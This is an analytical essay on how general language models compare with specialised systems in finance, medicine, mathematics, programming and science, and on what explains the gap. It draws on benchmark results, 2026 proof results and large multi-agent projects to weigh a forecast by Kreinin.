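In 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, on a mix of financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) reports that BloombergGPT clearly outperformed existing models on financial tasks and at least matched them on some general ones. The paper tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had no special financial training. GPT-4 scored higher than BloombergGPT at judging the sentiment of financial news and answering numerical questions about company reports. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so GPT-4 may have scored higher because it was a larger network and not because its training text was broader.

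Medical comparisons have the same problem. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), MedGemma, a medical version of Google's open model Gemma, averaged 78.5%, just behind two larger general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (80.2%) and DeepSeek-R1 (80.4%). MedGemma did well on factual multiple-choice questions, but it scored 81.7% on patient management plans and 87.7% on sequences of questions, compared with about 96% for the best general models.

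Comparing a medical model with the general model it came from largely removes the difference in size. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) made this comparison on questions that require critical reading of a biomedical article, with the full text in the prompt. Only one pair of models differed significantly under McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Several general models scored higher than their medical versions.

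*Medmarks* (2026) found more benefit from specialisation. Medical fine-tuning improved results on most of the study's datasets, and on open-ended tasks the medical model Baichuan M3 scored 0.568, compared with 0.516 for the general model Qwen3. The two studies' results may differ because a model that is given the article has less need to recall medical facts. Both studies test specialists made by further training a general model, so they measure what that training adds, but not how a system trained only on medicine would perform.

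### Mathematics

Mathematics is a closer parallel to chess, because Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned it much as AlphaZero learned chess. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), Google DeepMind translated about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof learned by trying to prove these statements. When it worked on a hard problem, it also generated and practised on millions of similar ones.

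AlphaProof helped DeepMind solve four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. In 2025, DeepMind's general reasoning model, Gemini Deep Think, solved five of six, a gold-medal score. The problems change every year, so a difference of one is weak evidence by itself. The mathematician Sang-il Oum pointed out a more lasting disadvantage for AlphaProof, which had to prove any theorem missing from Lean's library, while Deep Think could cite known theorems, as mathematicians do.

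In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought this maximum grew only slightly faster than n. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014, so doubling n multiplies this lower bound by about 2.02.

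OpenAI (2026) states that the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that had neither special training for mathematics nor software to guide its search for a proof. Broad knowledge probably helped, because the solution applies algebraic number theory to a problem in geometry. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom says a human would have needed a lot of time, a willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong, the idea of carrying his construction over to other number systems, and a good knowledge of a specialised theory to find it.

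The table adds three later results, as described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Anthropic's account of its work on Fermat's Last Theorem, and NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

| Result in 2026 | The developer's description of the model | Tools and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved | General-purpose reasoning model | Mathematicians checked the proof |
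| Navier–Stokes problem on fluid motion solved | Internal model | Many agents; Lean |
| Fermat's Last Theorem written in Lean | General-purpose internal research model | Dozens of agents; Lean; a shared graph of theorems |
| VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, proved | Internal research model | Lean |

An "internal research model" may have had extra training in mathematics, and a general-purpose model may have had a great deal of it too. Kreinin recalls in *LLMs aren’t world models* that he used to laugh at chatbots' attempts to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, until developers "flogged" the models to become good at maths. The evidence is therefore about general models with strong training in reasoning, often working in teams and with a proof checker. It doesn't show that a model becomes good at mathematics from training on general text alone.

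Some of this ability is available to ordinary users. OpenAI announced ten results from an unreleased version of its Astra model. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two already public models, Sol and Fable, then proved one of the ten in their chat interfaces, though by then users knew that the problem was worth trying.

Failures are less visible outside games. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, which took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro each on average, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 234 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. This is extraordinary in mathematics,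 but a chess player who found a good move in only 6% of positions would lose.

### Keeping track of a very long proof

Writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean required agents to keep track of a changing state, as chess does. In Anthropic's first attempts, the agents lost track of what the project had already proved and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that stores the theorems in a graph of their dependencies and helps agents decide what to prove next. The graph served roughly the same purpose as a written board does for a chatbot playing chess. In 11 days, the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems.

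The Russian article *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes how Anthropic later repeated the project with 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. This time the agents had only ordinary programming tools, a shared database and Git, a system for managing changes to code. In the first ten minutes, the lead agent created five database tables for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. For the hardest part, about 750 agents built a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep.

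The team finished in 28.7 hours with a proof one-seventh as long. Comparing that time with the earlier 11 days is unfair, because Anthropic supplied the main intermediate statements, the definitions and 47 lemmas from the earlier work. But the newer model set up its own record of the project's state, while the earlier agents needed outside software for this.

### Kreinin's forecast about code

In August 2025, Kreinin predicted that language models would never handle large code bases "autonomously". He argued that they would need a model of the program, and that they hadn't even learned to track chess pieces. By "never" he meant that this type of system can't do it, just as y = ax + b can't describe a parabola. He didn't rule out that some other kind of machine learning might succeed.

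Within about a year, language models had built several large programs with little human help:

- Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language, with about 100,000 lines of code, at a cost of roughly $20,000. Futurum Group's *Truth or Dare* reports that it could compile a working version of the Linux kernel.
- Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* reports that it starts on a laptop and has its own kernel, drivers, file storage and windows.
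- The first Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is more than five times as large as Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

The Lean project is the largest but also the easiest to divide, because once Lean has accepted a theorem, other agents can use it without knowing how its proof works. In an operating system, a change to one part can break another without producing an error message, so the operating system prototype is better evidence against the forecast.

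Existing products are a harder test, because people already depend on them and the reasons for past decisions may not be in the code. Willison reports that Claude now lands 65% of the product engineering changes for the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, though people still review critical changes. Models were much less reliable in June 2026 on FrontierCode, a benchmark of realistic programming tasks. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, scored 46.3% on the main set and 29.3% on the hardest part (Digital Applied, 2026).

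The forecast was wrong as Kreinin stated it. One could defend it by limiting it to old code bases that nobody supervises, or by denying that a model with tools and reward training is still a language model. But these agents still work by generating tokens, and Kreinin warned against the second defense when he wrote that people arguing in good faith should be able to tell whether a new system is still a language model.

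His inference from chess to code also fails, because Opus 4.6 handled chess poorly but still built the compiler. In *HalluWorld*, the model often misread a visible chess board, even when it reasoned in writing.

Kreinin may still be right that handling a large program requires a model of it. But the agents don't have to hold the whole program in their activations, because the code stays in files they can search and reread, much as a FEN preserves a chess position. They can also run the program to see what it does. In the compiler project, the agents recorded which approaches had failed and reserved tasks to avoid duplicating each other's work. The Anthropic researcher who ran the project spent most of his effort designing an environment where Claude could tell whether it was making progress. The project's success shows what a language model can do with files, tests and notes, but it is much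 weaker evidence that the model has a complete internal model of the program.

### Scans, proteins and weather

General models compete well on medical images, even though these are measurements. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compared general models that take both images and text with models adapted to medicine. The medical models had difficulty with rare types of image, and the paper describes general models as a viable alternative there. It also suggests that large general models trained to reason may be a better basis for clinical agents than smaller medical ones. But some of the models may have seen the test material during training.

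Chatbots probably compare less well with specialised systems at predicting protein structures and weather than they do in games. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures measured in laboratories. GraphCast, the company's weather model, learned from decades of reconstructed atmospheric data. Ordinary prose contains very little of either kind of data. But the developers mainly tested both systems against other specialised methods, so those tests don't measure how far behind a chatbot would be.

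OpenAI gives its general models extra help in such fields. IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists* reports that OpenAI's programme for academic researchers includes more than 75 "skills" for work such as genomics and protein modelling. This suggests that an unaided chatbot is not the best tool for that work, but a direct comparison would be stronger evidence.

### What explains the difference?

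Specialists still lead general models by a wide margin in chess, even though chess has millions of complete game records and software can check every move and the result of every game. Abundant text and automatic checking therefore can't be enough, even together, for a general model to match the specialists.

Automatic checking nevertheless helps in two ways. During training, it provides a reliable reward. Afterwards, it allows people to discard failures. If each independent attempt at a proof succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

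1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 6% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 95%. This overstates the benefit of repetition, because attempts by the same model often fail for the same reason and it can't solve some problems at all. In a game, having more moves hurts the model, because even rare mistakes add up over dozens of moves and a player can't take back a losing one. A proof checker can therefore make an unreliable model a source of reliable proofs, but a legality checker can't prevent legal blunders such as giving away the queen.

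The Understanding AI article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* discusses the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and released as 17 million lines of Lean. It raises the question of whether such ability extends far beyond mathematics and code, and the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. People write a lot about weddings, but no program can check a wedding plan the way Lean checks a proof. The medical results suggest that general models can do well without such a checker, at least compared with other language models.

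The effect of developer effort is hard to separate from that of automatic checking. Programming is valuable to customers, and both programming and mathematics give developers many tasks that software can grade, so effort and reliable rewards tend to go together. Kreinin's argument about incentives explains why chess gets less of both. A laboratory could isolate the effect of effort by training a leading chatbot on chess as intensively as on mathematics. The reward experiments on chess used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how well a leading chatbot would do.

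The need to track an exact state is easier to isolate. Gemini 2.5 Pro could program an invented chess variant correctly but forfeited nearly every game when it had to play the variant itself. Both tasks used the same written rules, and the model had no existing records of the game to rely on in either, so the obstacle was probably having to update the state repeatedly during play. The first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed for a similar reason, and an external record solved the problem there too.

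Speed also matters more in chess than in mathematics. Stockfish chooses better moves because it searches quickly, while a mathematician loses little if a proof takes three hours. Breadth matters less in chess because every game uses the same pieces on the same 64 squares, whereas a geometry problem may turn out to need number theory.

These comparisons can't show how much each factor contributes, because the domains differ in several of them at once. Proteins differ from mathematics in how much people write about them, how quickly anyone can check an answer, and how specialised the competing systems are. Researchers could test the effect of the amount of written material more cleanly by giving a model the same programming tasks, with the same automatic tests, in a popular language and in a rare one with similar features. If the model did much worse in the rare language, the most likely reason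 would be that less has been written about it.
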